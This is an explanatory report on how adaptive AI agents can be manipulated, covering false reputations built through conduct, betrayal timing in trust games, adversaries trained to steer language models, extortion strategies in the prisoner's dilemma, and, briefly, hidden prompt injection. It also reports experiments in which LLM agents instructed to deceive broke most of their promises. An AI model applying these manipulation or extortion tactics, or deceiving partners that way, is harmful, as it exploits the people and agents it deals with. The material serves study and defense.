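# Manipulating adaptive AI agents with misleading behavior

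## What is an adaptive agent, and what counts as a misleading signal?

An adaptive agent is one whose choices depend on what it has observed of its counterparty, the other party in a game, negotiation, trade or shared task. A poker program that calls more bets against an opponent who bluffs a lot is adaptive. So is a language-model purchasing agent that holds out longer against a seller who has cut the price after every refusal. Purchasing agents of this kind are entering ordinary commerce. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, describes software that already searches, compares and buys for consumers, in markets where each side's payoff depends on how the others behave over time.

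An agent benefits from adapting to its counterparties because most of them have habits, but adapting also lets them manipulate it. A seller who knows that the buyer's agent learns from past dealings can refuse every discount on three small orders, losing a little business, so that the agent has stopped haggling by the time the large order comes. The agent has learned something untrue, even though the seller never stated anything false. A deceiver is a counterparty that chooses actions partly to make the agent infer something false. Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from game theory that long predates language models, and experiments on language-model agents have begun to measure the problem.

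### The adaptation loop

An adaptive agent repeatedly observes a counterparty's action, predicts from the record so far how the counterparty is likely to act next, and responds to that prediction, which is called its opponent model. The counterparty then observes the response, which becomes evidence about the agent. Any action that informs the agent's prediction is a behavioral signal, whether or not anyone meant it as one.

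An agent can run the loop with simple counting. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) describes a classic rule in which the agent counts how often the opponent takes each action, assumes the opponent will play in proportion to those counts, and chooses whatever does best against that. A rock-paper-scissors bot used as a test case in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) illustrates the fourth step, being observed. After each round, the bot records whether the player repeated the previous move, switched to the move that beats it, or switched to the move it beats. The bot then plays to beat whichever of these habits has been most common. A player who leans on one habit makes it easier to predict, so that habit's chance of winning the next round can only stay the same or fall.

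Language models can do the same with no special programming. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four models play 300-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots that human subjects had faced earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 found the patterns in the simpler bots sooner than people did and won more often. The smaller GPT OSS 120B got worse as the match went on, perhaps because it could not handle a long history. The researchers then searched for short computer programs that would predict each player's moves. The best program for humans tracked only how often the opponent chose each move, while those for the stronger models tracked what the opponent tended to do after particular earlier moves. None of the programs allowed for an opponent that was modelling the player in return. The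 programs were fitted to behavior in one game, so they do not prove what goes on inside the models, but they suggest that the first three steps of the loop come more readily than attention to the fourth, a weakness that a deceiver can exploit.

The evidence can be stored in several places, most directly in the prompt, the text a model receives as input. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) prints its prompt, which contains the rules and payoffs, a list of what each side chose in recent rounds, and a request to think step by step about what the opponent is likely to do. Only the text changes, while the model's weights, the numerical parameters set in training, stay fixed. This is called in-context adaptation. Models can also acquire this ability through training. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*,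 Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models against randomly drawn opponents without telling them which opponent they faced. The models learned to identify a new opponent from its moves and settle on a good reply within a single 100-round episode.

Stored memory is a second route. An AI agent usually consists of a model plus software for memory, planning and tools, and *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the agent's behavior comes from the whole arrangement. In the experiments in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent ended a round by giving every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5 and a short assessment. The software added these to the agent's planning prompt for the next round, so a mistaken impression can persist as a score.

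The slowest way for an agent to adapt is by updating its weights. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) retrained a small language model on its own results after every 20 rounds of play. A second model, which updated only after five of these 20-round episodes, learned to steer the first model's training through its choice of moves alone.

Opponent models also differ in how visible they are. Most language-model agents model their opponent implicitly, within the reasoning that produces their next move. *SOM* (2026) proposes building an explicit opponent model first and then predicting from it, which at least gives a designer something to inspect.

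### Best responses and what they risk

Rock-paper-scissors shows the central trade-off. The winner of a round gains 1, the loser loses 1, and a tie is worth 0. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose an opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. An agent that always plays paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors, so it expects 0.50 − 0.25 = +0.25 a round. Paper is the best response here, meaning the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other party, but it may stop being the best response if the opponent changes strategy.

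| The agent plays | Against 50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors | If the opponent switches to all scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | +1 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | 0 |
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the equilibrium strategy. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each earns zero on average against any opponent, even one that only plays rock. Ganzfried and Sun give the example of an opponent who has played rock a thousand times in a row, against whom an agent should surely play paper more than a third of the time.

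Exploitability puts a number on what the agent risks by doing so. In the notation of Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, a strategy σ has exploitability

ε(σ) = v(BR(σ), σ) − v*,

where v(BR(σ), σ) is what the opponent earns by playing its best response to σ, and v* is what the opponent earns in equilibrium. Here v* is zero. The equilibrium mix has exploitability 0, the rock-heavy opponent 0.25, and the agent that always plays paper 1. To collect a quarter of a point a round, the agent has exposed itself to losing a whole one. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, make the general point that earning as much as possible from fallible opponents leads naturally to play that others could exploit. Safe exploitation is the attempt to take some of the profit while keeping a guaranteed minimum.

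Whether a deceiver would bother is a separate matter, since the bait costs something. Let the agent use the counting rule, and let the opponent play its rock-heavy mix for 40 rounds, leaving counts of 20 rock, 10 paper and 10 scissors. If the agent played paper throughout, the opponent is down about 10 points. Now it switches to scissors. The agent's counters still favor paper for the next five rounds, and on the sixth, rock and paper look equally good. The opponent therefore wins back only 5 or 6 points before the agent catches up. At even stakes this bait loses money. It would pay if the stakes more than doubled after round 40, or if the opponent went on anticipating the agent's next move, which is not hard against a rule that always picks the top-scoring reply. (Learning theory has its own measure of how badly such a rule does, called regret: the gap between what a learner earned and what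 its best fixed action would have earned against the same play.)

Most real interactions are general-sum, meaning that both sides can gain or both can lose. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose simultaneously in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a version in which mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting yields a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. But when the game repeats and neither player knows which round is the last, defecting now can lead the other player to stop cooperating later, so cooperation can last.

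Equilibrium play offers much less protection here because, as Ganzfried and Sun point out, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its value against every opponent only in two-player zero-sum games. Other games may have many equilibria, and the counterparty may be following a different one or none at all. An agent that always defects gets at least 1 a round, but if the counterparty is willing to cooperate, the agent gives up most of the available payoff. To do better, it has to judge whether the counterparty will cooperate, and it has little evidence except the counterparty's behavior. Even an accurate judgment can leave the agent open to extortion, in which the counterparty chooses a strategy that makes the agent's best adaptation mostly benefit the counterparty.

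### Conduct, statements and smuggled instructions

A counterparty can mislead an agent through what it does or what it says. Someone can also tamper with the agent's input, which is where security research has concentrated. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls it indirect prompt injection when a third party plants text in a web page, email or document that a model will read. The attack works because language models take in data and instructions through the same channel. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* gives examples of instructions hidden in HTML comments, page styling and image metadata. The study classifies these separately from content that doesn't change the agent's instructions but skews its reasoning with an emotional or authoritative tone. Defenses against injection are imperfect, but they can look for instructions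 where none belong, such as in a price list. The mitigations NIST lists include filtering instructions out of third-party data and marking which parts of the input the model should trust.

False statements are harder to spot immediately, but an agent can often check them later against what the speaker does. Tirapongprasert and colleagues instructed some of their agents to deceive and let all of them send a message each round. The deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. Their messages carried 0.02 bits of information about their next action, compared with roughly half a bit for the other agents, so a partner who compared messages with actions could learn to ignore them. Broken promises are not always harmful, though. Shi and colleagues had groups of five agents play the Diner's Dilemma, in which guests split a restaurant bill and each is tempted to order the expensive dish.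 Llama-4-Maverick agents broke their announcements 98% of the time by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They earned more than the equilibrium payoff.

A filter can catch almost nothing in misleading behavior because each action can be legitimate on its own. Scissors is a legal move in rock-paper-scissors, a seller has the right to refuse a discount, and a lender hopes to see a small loan repaid on time. The actions mislead through their sequence and a plan that the agent cannot see. The agent also can't discard these signals, as it might remove a suspicious paragraph from a document, because they are the evidence it adapts to.

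Conduct has one advantage over talk as evidence: misleading behavior usually requires the deceiver to give something up, as the rock-heavy opponent did, while talk requires no sacrifice. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, describes research on agents that act to convince an observer they are pursuing a false goal, often by sacrificing real reward in the short term. The need for sacrifice deters some deceivers, which gives observers good reason to trust actions over words. A deceiver willing to make the sacrifice can therefore be more convincing than one that only makes promises. Messages can then help it get away with the misleading conduct. In a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource, Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that a lone deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 when the players could send them. Many of the deceptive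 agent's messages were false pledges to do its share of the upkeep.

### Deception, noise and honest change

Most existing definitions of deception by AI agents concern agents that mislead their users, but they also help decide what counts as a misleading signal. *DecepEval* (2026) counts misleading actions as well as statements, provided they serve the agent's objectives. *AgentDecept* (2026) makes no claim about intent and looks for a material misrepresentation in the record. Under its definition, a changed plan, a tool error or a failed task is not enough by itself, and honest uncertainty does not count. This report's definition of a deceiver depends on purpose, which is a practical difficulty because an agent cannot observe another party's purpose.

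Ganzfried and Sun illustrate this with poker. An opponent plays very cautiously for a while and then turns aggressive. It may have planned the switch, waiting for others to start exploiting its caution. It may have been dealt poor cards, noticed that it looked timid, and decided to use that. Or it may just be improving. Other players see the same behavior in all three cases, and those who keep playing as if the opponent were cautious lose just as much.

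Plain noise is the least harmful source of error. Ganzfried and Sun show that if every probability in an opponent model is off by less than δ, the expected payoff of a given strategy is off by less than M × N × δ, where M is the largest payoff in absolute value and N is the number of actions. In rock-paper-scissors this bound is 3δ, so errors of up to 0.02 in each probability change the expected payoff by no more than 0.06 a round. Sampling error also shrinks with more observations. A deceiver can cause much larger errors. In the earlier example, the model put the probability of scissors at 25% when it had become 100%.

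Noise can also hide deliberate defection. Tirapongprasert and colleagues' software flipped each intended action with 10% probability, so no player could be sure whether a defection was deliberate. Over a 30-round game, a player who always means to cooperate will defect three times on average, and one who means to defect in a tenth of the rounds will defect between five and six times. But the player who always means to cooperate will still defect five or more times in over a sixth of games, so a partner who treats five defections as proof of bad faith will regularly punish innocent players. Such mistakes are damaging. In one silent game between two agents with no instruction to deceive, one defected in round 6 to test its opponent. The two began retaliating out of step with each other, and from round 20 onward both defected every time.

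Honest changes of strategy can look as abrupt as deceptive ones. In the Diner's Dilemma of Shi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 agents broke all of their announcements in the first round but only 6% in the second, after seeing the first round's outcome. Another player that had decided after the first round that their announcements were unreliable would have held a false model of them, even though nobody had tried to create it.

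How well an agent handles misleading signals depends partly on which explanations it was ready to consider. Kang treats the transcript of a game as evidence about the opponent's strategy and proves that agents which learn from it in a roughly Bayesian way, updating their beliefs in proportion to the evidence, eventually come close to equilibrium play. The proof assumes that the agents' starting beliefs give some weight to the opponent's actual strategy, and it doesn't cover games such as rock-paper-scissors that have no equilibrium in fixed moves. An agent that considers only opponents who never change their behavior gives no weight to one that cooperates for forty rounds and then defects. It will take each friendly move as more evidence that the opponent is friendly, so it will be most confident in round forty, just before the opponent defects.

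## How can an opponent build a false reputation and profit from it?

An opponent can accept losses to establish a pattern of behavior, then profit by breaking the pattern while the agent still believes in it. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) retells the story of a waiter called Vincent who did this. When the first guest in a large party chose a starter, Vincent would advise against it and suggest a cheaper one. This made him seem to care more about the guests than about the bill, so he could then recommend the most expensive wine. He lost a little on the starter and gained a good deal more on the wine and the tip.

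The economist Joel Sobel formalised this idea in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), which models an agent that must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. Someone who keeps providing accurate information or useful services becomes credible, and may at some point benefit from exploiting that credibility. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, point out that this gives an enemy a reason to behave like a friend. While a patient enemy is still building credibility, it can act exactly as a real friend would, so the agent cannot tell them apart by watching more closely and can only consider what an enemy would gain by waiting.

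A reputation for aggression can also be profitable. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) showed that predation, such as selling at a loss to drive out a rival, can make sense for a firm that faces several potential rivals. Economists used to argue that predation was irrational because there are cheaper ways to win a monopoly, but fighting the early rivals also gives the firm a reputation that keeps the others out. The seller who refuses every discount on small orders is doing much the same thing.

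People who build game-playing programs met two-phase manipulation from the victim's side. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, call it the get-taught-and-exploited problem, a term they take from earlier research. (Safe exploitation is one attempt to cap what such an opponent can win.)

Their own poker program shows how teaching produces delay. The program begins as if it had already watched the opponent play some number of imaginary hands at equilibrium frequencies, and then adds the real hands to the count. In a given situation, its estimate of how often the opponent takes an action is

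(p* × N + c) / (N + n),

where p* is the equilibrium frequency, N the number of imaginary hands, n the number of real ones, and c how often the opponent took the action in those. Suppose that equilibrium play raises half the time and N is 10. An opponent who never raises in the first 40 hands brings the estimate down to 5/50, or 10%. If it now raises every time, the estimate is still only 25% after 10 more hands, and takes 40 hands to get back to 50%. Had the opponent kept quiet for 80 hands, the recovery would have taken 80. The opponent buys one hand of delay with each hand of teaching.

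### The arithmetic of a betrayal

In the trust game, a standard experiment in economics, an investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and decides how many to give to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor gives all 20 and the trustee returns half of the resulting 60, each makes 30 that round, or 300 if they do the same in all ten. An investor who never gives anything keeps 200, and the trustee gets nothing.

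The trustee can return half until L rounds remain, then keep everything. If the investor doesn't react, the trustee makes 30 in each honest round and 60 in each dishonest one, for a total of 300 + 30L, while the investor makes 300 − 30L. With betrayal in the last three rounds, the trustee makes 390 and the investor makes 210.

The honest phase is worthwhile only if the investor reacts to cheating; otherwise, the trustee should cheat from the first round. Suppose the investor stops investing after r rounds of zero repayment. The trustee then earns a total of 30(10 − L) + 60 × (the smaller of r and L).

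| Trustee keeps everything in the last | Investor stops after 1 bad round | Investor stops after 3 bad rounds | Investor never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 330 | 330 | 330 |
| 2 rounds | 300 | 360 | 360 |
| 3 rounds | 270 | 390 | 390 |
| 6 rounds | 180 | 300 | 480 |
| 10 rounds | 60 | 180 | 600 |

A trustee gains most by betraying when exactly r rounds are left, which earns 30r more than staying honest. If the trustee betrays earlier, the investor stops investing before the game ends. If the trustee knows which round is last, even the quickest investor loses 30, because there is no next round in which to react.

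If the game has no fixed end but continues after each round with probability p, honest play is worth 30/(1 − p) to the trustee. Keeping everything from now on is worth 60(1 − pʳ)/(1 − p) if the investor stops after r bad rounds, so betrayal is more profitable only if pʳ is below one half. When p is 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, the same length as before. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ about 0.48, the trustee gains nothing from outright betrayal if the investor stops within six bad rounds.

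But a trustee can sometimes do better than outright betrayal. If an investor stops only after two zero repayments in a row, a trustee who keeps everything in one round and returns half in the next, over and over, never triggers the rule and makes 450 to the investor's 150. A patient investor can therefore lose more than the delay before it stops would alone suggest, if the trustee knows the investor's stopping rule.

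### When both sides know the last round

If the investor also knows which round is last, it should expect to lose its money in that round and invest nothing. But then the trustee has no reason to behave in round nine, so the investor should not invest in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This implies that nobody could build a reputation in a game with a known end. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, note that people plainly try to, and explain reputation by adding a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs to the theory. According to Salonen and Wiberg's summary of the result, if the game is long, even a very small chance that the other party really is what it appears to be is enough to sustain the reputation until perhaps the last few periods.

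Salonen and Wiberg work through an example in which a board fills a post in each of five periods. A dull candidate is worth 0.5 to the board for certain. An able candidate is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board likes and 0 if he follows the opposite policy. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the able candidate is sincere and prefers the board's policy. Otherwise he is hostile, and when he holds the post he gets 2 from following the board's policy and 3 from following his own. When he doesn't hold the post, he gets 1 from pursuing his own policy.

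For a single period, the board would pick the dull candidate, since the able one is worth only a third on average. Over five periods, there is an equilibrium in which it appoints the able candidate for the first four. The hostile type follows the board's policy for three periods, chooses between that policy and his own with equal probability in the fourth, and follows his own in the fifth. If he follows the board's policy in the fourth, the board's belief that he is sincere rises to exactly one half, and it becomes indifferent between the candidates. The hostile type expects to gain 10 in total by pretending. If he instead followed his own policy in the first period, he would get 3 in that period and 1 in each of the remaining four, a total of 7.

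The board also benefits. Even when the candidate is hostile, the board's expected payoff over the five periods is about 3.9, compared with the 2.5 it would have received from the dull candidate. The victim keeps the benefits of the good behavior that builds the false reputation, and these can be large. The harm depends on how much is at stake when the good behavior ends and on whether the victim has taken that ending into account. Equilibrium theory assumes that the board in this example has done so perfectly.

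### Do people allow for it?

Ettinger and Jehiel put 417 people, mostly Paris undergraduates, through several versions of a game based on Sobel's. In each of 20 periods, a sender learns whether the true state is 0 or 1 and sends a message about it. The receiver picks a number between 0 and 1, earns more the closer it is to the truth, and then learns whether the message was true. The fifth period counts five times as much as any other. In the main version, a fifth of the senders were machines that always told the truth, and the rest were people paid to get the receiver to pick a number as far from the truth as possible.

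A patient liar tells the truth for four periods and lies in the fifth. Equilibrium theory predicted that about 14% of the human senders would do this, but 28% did. These patient liars averaged 361 points over the first five periods, while senders who lied earlier averaged 292. In equilibrium, the two groups should have earned the same.

The experimenters had told receivers that human senders lie half the time on average, and Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that many mistakenly took this to mean half the time in every period. On that assumption, a human would tell the truth four times in a row only one time in 16. After four true messages, the receiver's belief that the sender is a machine would therefore rise from 20% to 80%, and the chance of a lie in the next period would seem to be 10%. The actual chance was about even, because patient liars slightly outnumbered machines. Among receivers who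 had seen no lie by then, 57% had never lowered their trust from one period to the next, including in the fifth. Only 24% had grown more trusting and then turned cautious in the fifth period, when it mattered. The cautious group could expect to earn 695 points over the five periods, compared with 615 for the trusting group.

The trusting receivers calculated correctly but had not considered the kind of sender they were facing, much like the agent that considers only opponents who never change. Telling the receivers what the senders were paid to do made little difference in the first two plays, though they began to learn after more plays.

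The size of the prize matters as well as its timing, and a counterparty can often influence both. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies an adviser who reports to a decision-maker whose aims may be biased. A biased decision-maker may act against her own interest for now, because the adviser will stop giving her information once he knows she is biased. If the potential conflict is large, the arrangement that serves both sides best starts with small stakes and raises them over time, so that she always has more to lose by revealing herself. The larger the conflict, the smaller the initial stakes and the faster they grow. An agent can therefore learn little from seeing its orders or loans to a new partner grow gradually, because prudent partners choose that pattern and it also gives a deceiver the most to gain at the end.

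A deceiver may be able to gain some of a language model's trust through conversation alone. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents running on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3 exchange three rounds of friendly conversation. Afterwards, one agent was significantly easier for the other to persuade with the same arguments. In investment games the models cooperated readily, but mainly when the stakes were low, which would limit how much a deceiver could gain from small talk alone. How much the models said they trusted each other was either barely related to their behavior or strongly and negatively related to it.

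### Training an adversary against language models

The deceivers described so far followed simple plans that a person could write down. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a program to find its own plan. It applied a method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 that it had adapted from *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020), which developed the method for human subjects.

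The researchers first ran each model through a task 100 or 200 times without manipulating it. They used these records to train a recurrent neural network, a small network that carries a memory from step to step, to predict the model's next choice. This network then served as a stand-in for the model while they trained a second program, the adversary, by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and favors those that bring more reward. Training on the stand-in meant that the adversary didn't have to query the real model thousands of times. When the adversary was used against the real model, the stand-in tracked the model's actual choices to give the adversary a running estimate of what the model had learned so far.

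In a two-armed bandit task, the model chose 100 times between visiting Planet X and Planet Y to look for gold. Without an adversary, each visit had a 25% chance of yielding gold. The adversary tried to make the model choose X by deciding which visits would yield gold. It had to allot exactly 25 rewards to each planet, so it could not simply give X more.

The adversary got around the constraint by timing its payouts. It first placed many on X until the model preferred that option. Once the stand-in predicted that the model would almost certainly choose X again, the adversary assigned payouts to Y, where they would go uncollected. Zhang and colleagues describe this as burning the rewards of the other option. The adversary also held back some of the payouts on X and released one whenever the model's preference started to weaken.

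The trust game followed the rules above, with the language model as investor and the adversary as trustee. In each round, the adversary chose to return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Its goal here was to make as much as possible for itself over the ten rounds.

| Model | Chose Planet X without an adversary | Chose Planet X with an adversary | Trust game against the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% | Adversary made 377, far more than the model |
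| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% | Adversary made less than the model |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% | Adversary made 205, the model 224 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% | Adversary made less than the model |

Of the two tasks, only the trust game has a counterparty. In the bandit task, the adversary controls the rewards, as the operator of a marketplace might by deciding which searches succeed. The model doesn't necessarily lose anything by being steered. If it visits X every time, it collects all 25 of X's payouts, which is what it could have expected from any pattern of visits before the adversary arrived. The 95% for DeepSeek-V3 therefore measures how far the adversary could steer the model, not how much the model lost.

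The trust game does measure loss. The adversary took 377 units from GPT-3.5, well above the 300 that an honest trustee would make from a fully trusting investor. Gemini-1.5 did better, but it finished only 24 units ahead of where it would have been if it had invested nothing. Each unit invested adds two to the players' combined total, so a total of 429 means that Gemini-1.5 invested about 115 of its 200 units. To keep it investing, the adversary had to return roughly 40% of what it received, which is more than the third an investor needs to break even.

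The results for people fell between these two. Dezfouli and colleagues tested their adversaries on human choice, on a task in which subjects have to hold back a response, and on the trust game, and report success in all three. According to Zhang and colleagues, the profit-seeking adversary in the trust game earned 273 on average against 209 people, who, like GPT-3.5, tended to keep investing after low repayments. Still, an honest trustee could have earned more than 273 from a partner who trusted it completely, so even efficient deception can be less profitable than honesty.

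All four language models are far behind current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to how easily anyone could steer an agent today. The prompts also asked for only a letter or number, which left the models no room to reason about what the other side was doing. The newer models that Wang and colleagues tested at rock-paper-scissors picked up simple patterns faster than people. Such a model might drop a false pattern sooner, but it might also learn one sooner, and a deceiver would then need a shorter first phase and give up less during it.

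### Why the same models were steerable in one task and hard to exploit in the other

Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast to rigidity. In the bandit task, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 tried both planets briefly, then stayed with one as soon as it gave a reward. After an unrewarded visit, they switched planets far less often than people did, by around 40 percentage points. Without an adversary, GPT-4 chose Planet X 57% of the time on average, but this average hides the rigidity because some runs were almost entirely X and others almost entirely Y. The adversary only had to supply the early rewards that determined which planet the model settled on. GPT-3.5 was harder to keep on X because it kept experimenting, and it began to leave X when the rewards there ran out.

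In the trust game, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 were rigid in a different way, rarely investing more than 10 units even after a trustee had returned nearly everything. The adversary could build a good reputation by returning money, but this didn't lead to larger investments, so it had little to gain from betraying that trust. It also had to keep making generous repayments now and then to keep the two models investing.

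Rigidity alone can't have protected them, though. If an investor put in 10 units every round regardless, the trustee could keep everything from the first round on and finish with 300 units to the investor's 100. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 were safe because they invested little at first and needed repeated repayments to continue. In the bandit task, the models had no such cautious starting point because neither planet was safer than the other, so they got into the habit of choosing whichever rewarded them first.

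The results for GPT-3.5 fit this explanation better than the researchers' own, which is that its tendency to explore made it vulnerable in the trust game. They report that it kept investing heavily through a run of low repayments. This is a slow reaction to losses, which corresponds to the long lag in the earlier calculation. An investor who was really exploring would have tried investing less. Two-phase manipulation works on an agent that responds to good behavior but is slow to respond when the behavior turns bad. The three rigid models met both conditions in the bandit task. In the trust game, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 did not respond to good behavior. Gemini-1.5 did invest more after high repayments, but it seems to have reacted quickly to low ones.

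Caution lowered earnings when Zhang and colleagues replaced the adversary with one trained to make both sides' earnings equal. People recognized the fair treatment and kept their investments high, and both they and the adversary did well. Gemini-1.5 invested more after generous early repayments and then held steady. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 steadily cut their investments even when the repayments were reasonable, and both they and the adversary earned little.

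## How can an opponent extort an agent that keeps adapting?

An opponent can extort an agent even if the agent notices everything and adjusts correctly. The opponent rewards the agent for concessions and punishes it for holding back, at rates that make each concession worth a little to the agent and a lot to the opponent. For example, a supplier might deliver slightly faster whenever a buyer's agent accepts a higher price. If the faster delivery is worth slightly more than the extra cost, an agent that looks for better results will keep accepting, and most of the gain from the relationship will go to the supplier. The supplier never has to break a pattern, unlike a trustee who keeps everything in the last few rounds and profits from the investor's delay in noticing.

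### A strategy that fixes the split

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one player can impose such an arrangement alone. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved this with strategies that look back only one round. Call the extorter X and the victim Y. Let s_X and s_Y be their average payoffs per round over a long game, and let P be the payoff for mutual defection. X can choose a strategy that guarantees

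s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

whatever Y does. The number χ (chi) is the extortion factor. With χ = 3, X gains three points above the mutual-defection payoff for every point that Y gains above it. Press and Dyson call these zero-determinant strategies, after the matrix calculation that led to them.

Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, with 1 each for mutual defection. After every round, X subtracts 1 from each player's payoff, then subtracts three times Y's result from its own. It adds 1/26 of that number to 1 if it has just cooperated, or to 0 if it has just defected. The sum is the probability that X cooperates in the next round.

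| Last round | X's payoff | Y's payoff | Ledger entry | X now cooperates with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | 0 | 5 | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 5 | 0 | 4 − 3 × (−1) = +7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities in the last column are the ones Press and Dyson give for χ = 3. They work because X has to stop cooperating before it can start again, so over a long game it must start and stop about equally often. The chances of starting and stopping are proportional to the ledger entries, so those entries must also average zero, which is the equation above. Y's choices affect which rows come up, but they can't change this long-run average. In a game of T rounds, the expected average entry can be as far as 26/T from zero.

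If Y cooperates in every round, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. This gives Y an average payoff of 21/11, or about 1.91, and X an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. Press and Dyson report the same figures. If Y cooperates at random in only some rounds, both do worse.

| Share of rounds in which Y cooperates | Y's average | X's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half | 1.52 | 2.56 |
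| Three quarters | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| All | 1.91 | 3.73 |

An agent that tries small changes in its behavior and keeps whatever raises its score will move down this table. Press and Dyson simulated such an agent against an extorter with χ = 5. In all ten runs they plot, the agent ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 to the extorter's 3.94. They think this happens generally, though they did not prove it.

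X can't raise χ forever. Its best score approaches 13/3, or about 4.33, as χ grows, but Y's best score falls toward 1, and then Y has no reason to cooperate. (The limit of 13/3 is also the Stackelberg payoff here, the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy to which the other best-responds.)

Y also cannot escape by remembering more of the game or changing its strategy quickly. Press and Dyson prove that, from X's side, any such behavior is equivalent to some fixed strategy with a one-round memory. A related strategy lets X set Y's average score anywhere from 1 to 3, regardless of what Y does. X could then vary that score slowly to reward any property of Y's last 1,000 moves, teaching Y a habit unrelated to the game. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion with Dyson and others, Press describes how he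 stumbled on such strategies. His search program kept crashing because he had assumed that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score.

An agent that gives in to a fixed strategy of this kind has learned nothing false about its payoffs, since it does earn more by cooperating more. Its mistake, if it makes one, is to treat the opponent's strategy as unchangeable. Press and Dyson say that a player has a theory of mind if it realizes that the other side has chosen a strategy and could change it in response. They call players that don't realize this "evolutionary". In the same discussion, the game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak object to that term because evolution happens to populations, and these players merely adapt.

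### Refusing the terms

A victim who understands the arrangement can refuse it by defecting. The repeated game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. At χ = 3, Y loses 10/11 of a point per round by refusing, and X loses 30/11. Y takes the loss in the hope that X will lower χ, perhaps all the way to the fair value of 1. If X has fixed its strategy and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch", Y gives up its points for nothing. An extorter that would give way under pressure therefore has a reason to send a misleading signal by appearing indifferent to the victim's protests.

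Y can also resist extortion without recognizing it, for example by playing tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. In a long game, tit-for-tat gives both players the same average payoff. Equal payoffs satisfy the extortion equation only if both are 1, so an extorter with any χ above 1 earns 1 against tit-for-tat, while a fair player can earn 3. An extorter that tried different values of χ would learn to be fair. *Outlearning extortioners* looks for "unbending" strategies that foster fairness in this way.

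People do refuse to give in to extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without telling them what kind of opponent they faced. Two programs were extortionate and two were generous, designed to encourage cooperation but not to come out ahead. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyzed the data, gives the payoffs as 50, 30, 10 and 0 euro cents.

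The strongly extortionate program used χ = 3. A student who cooperated fully would have averaged about 19 cents a round and given the program 37. The students actually averaged about 13 cents and the program 19. The program still beat them, as the equation guarantees, but it earned less than the strongly generous program, which made almost 24 cents. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds with the two extorters and in 68% with the two generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter never cooperated.

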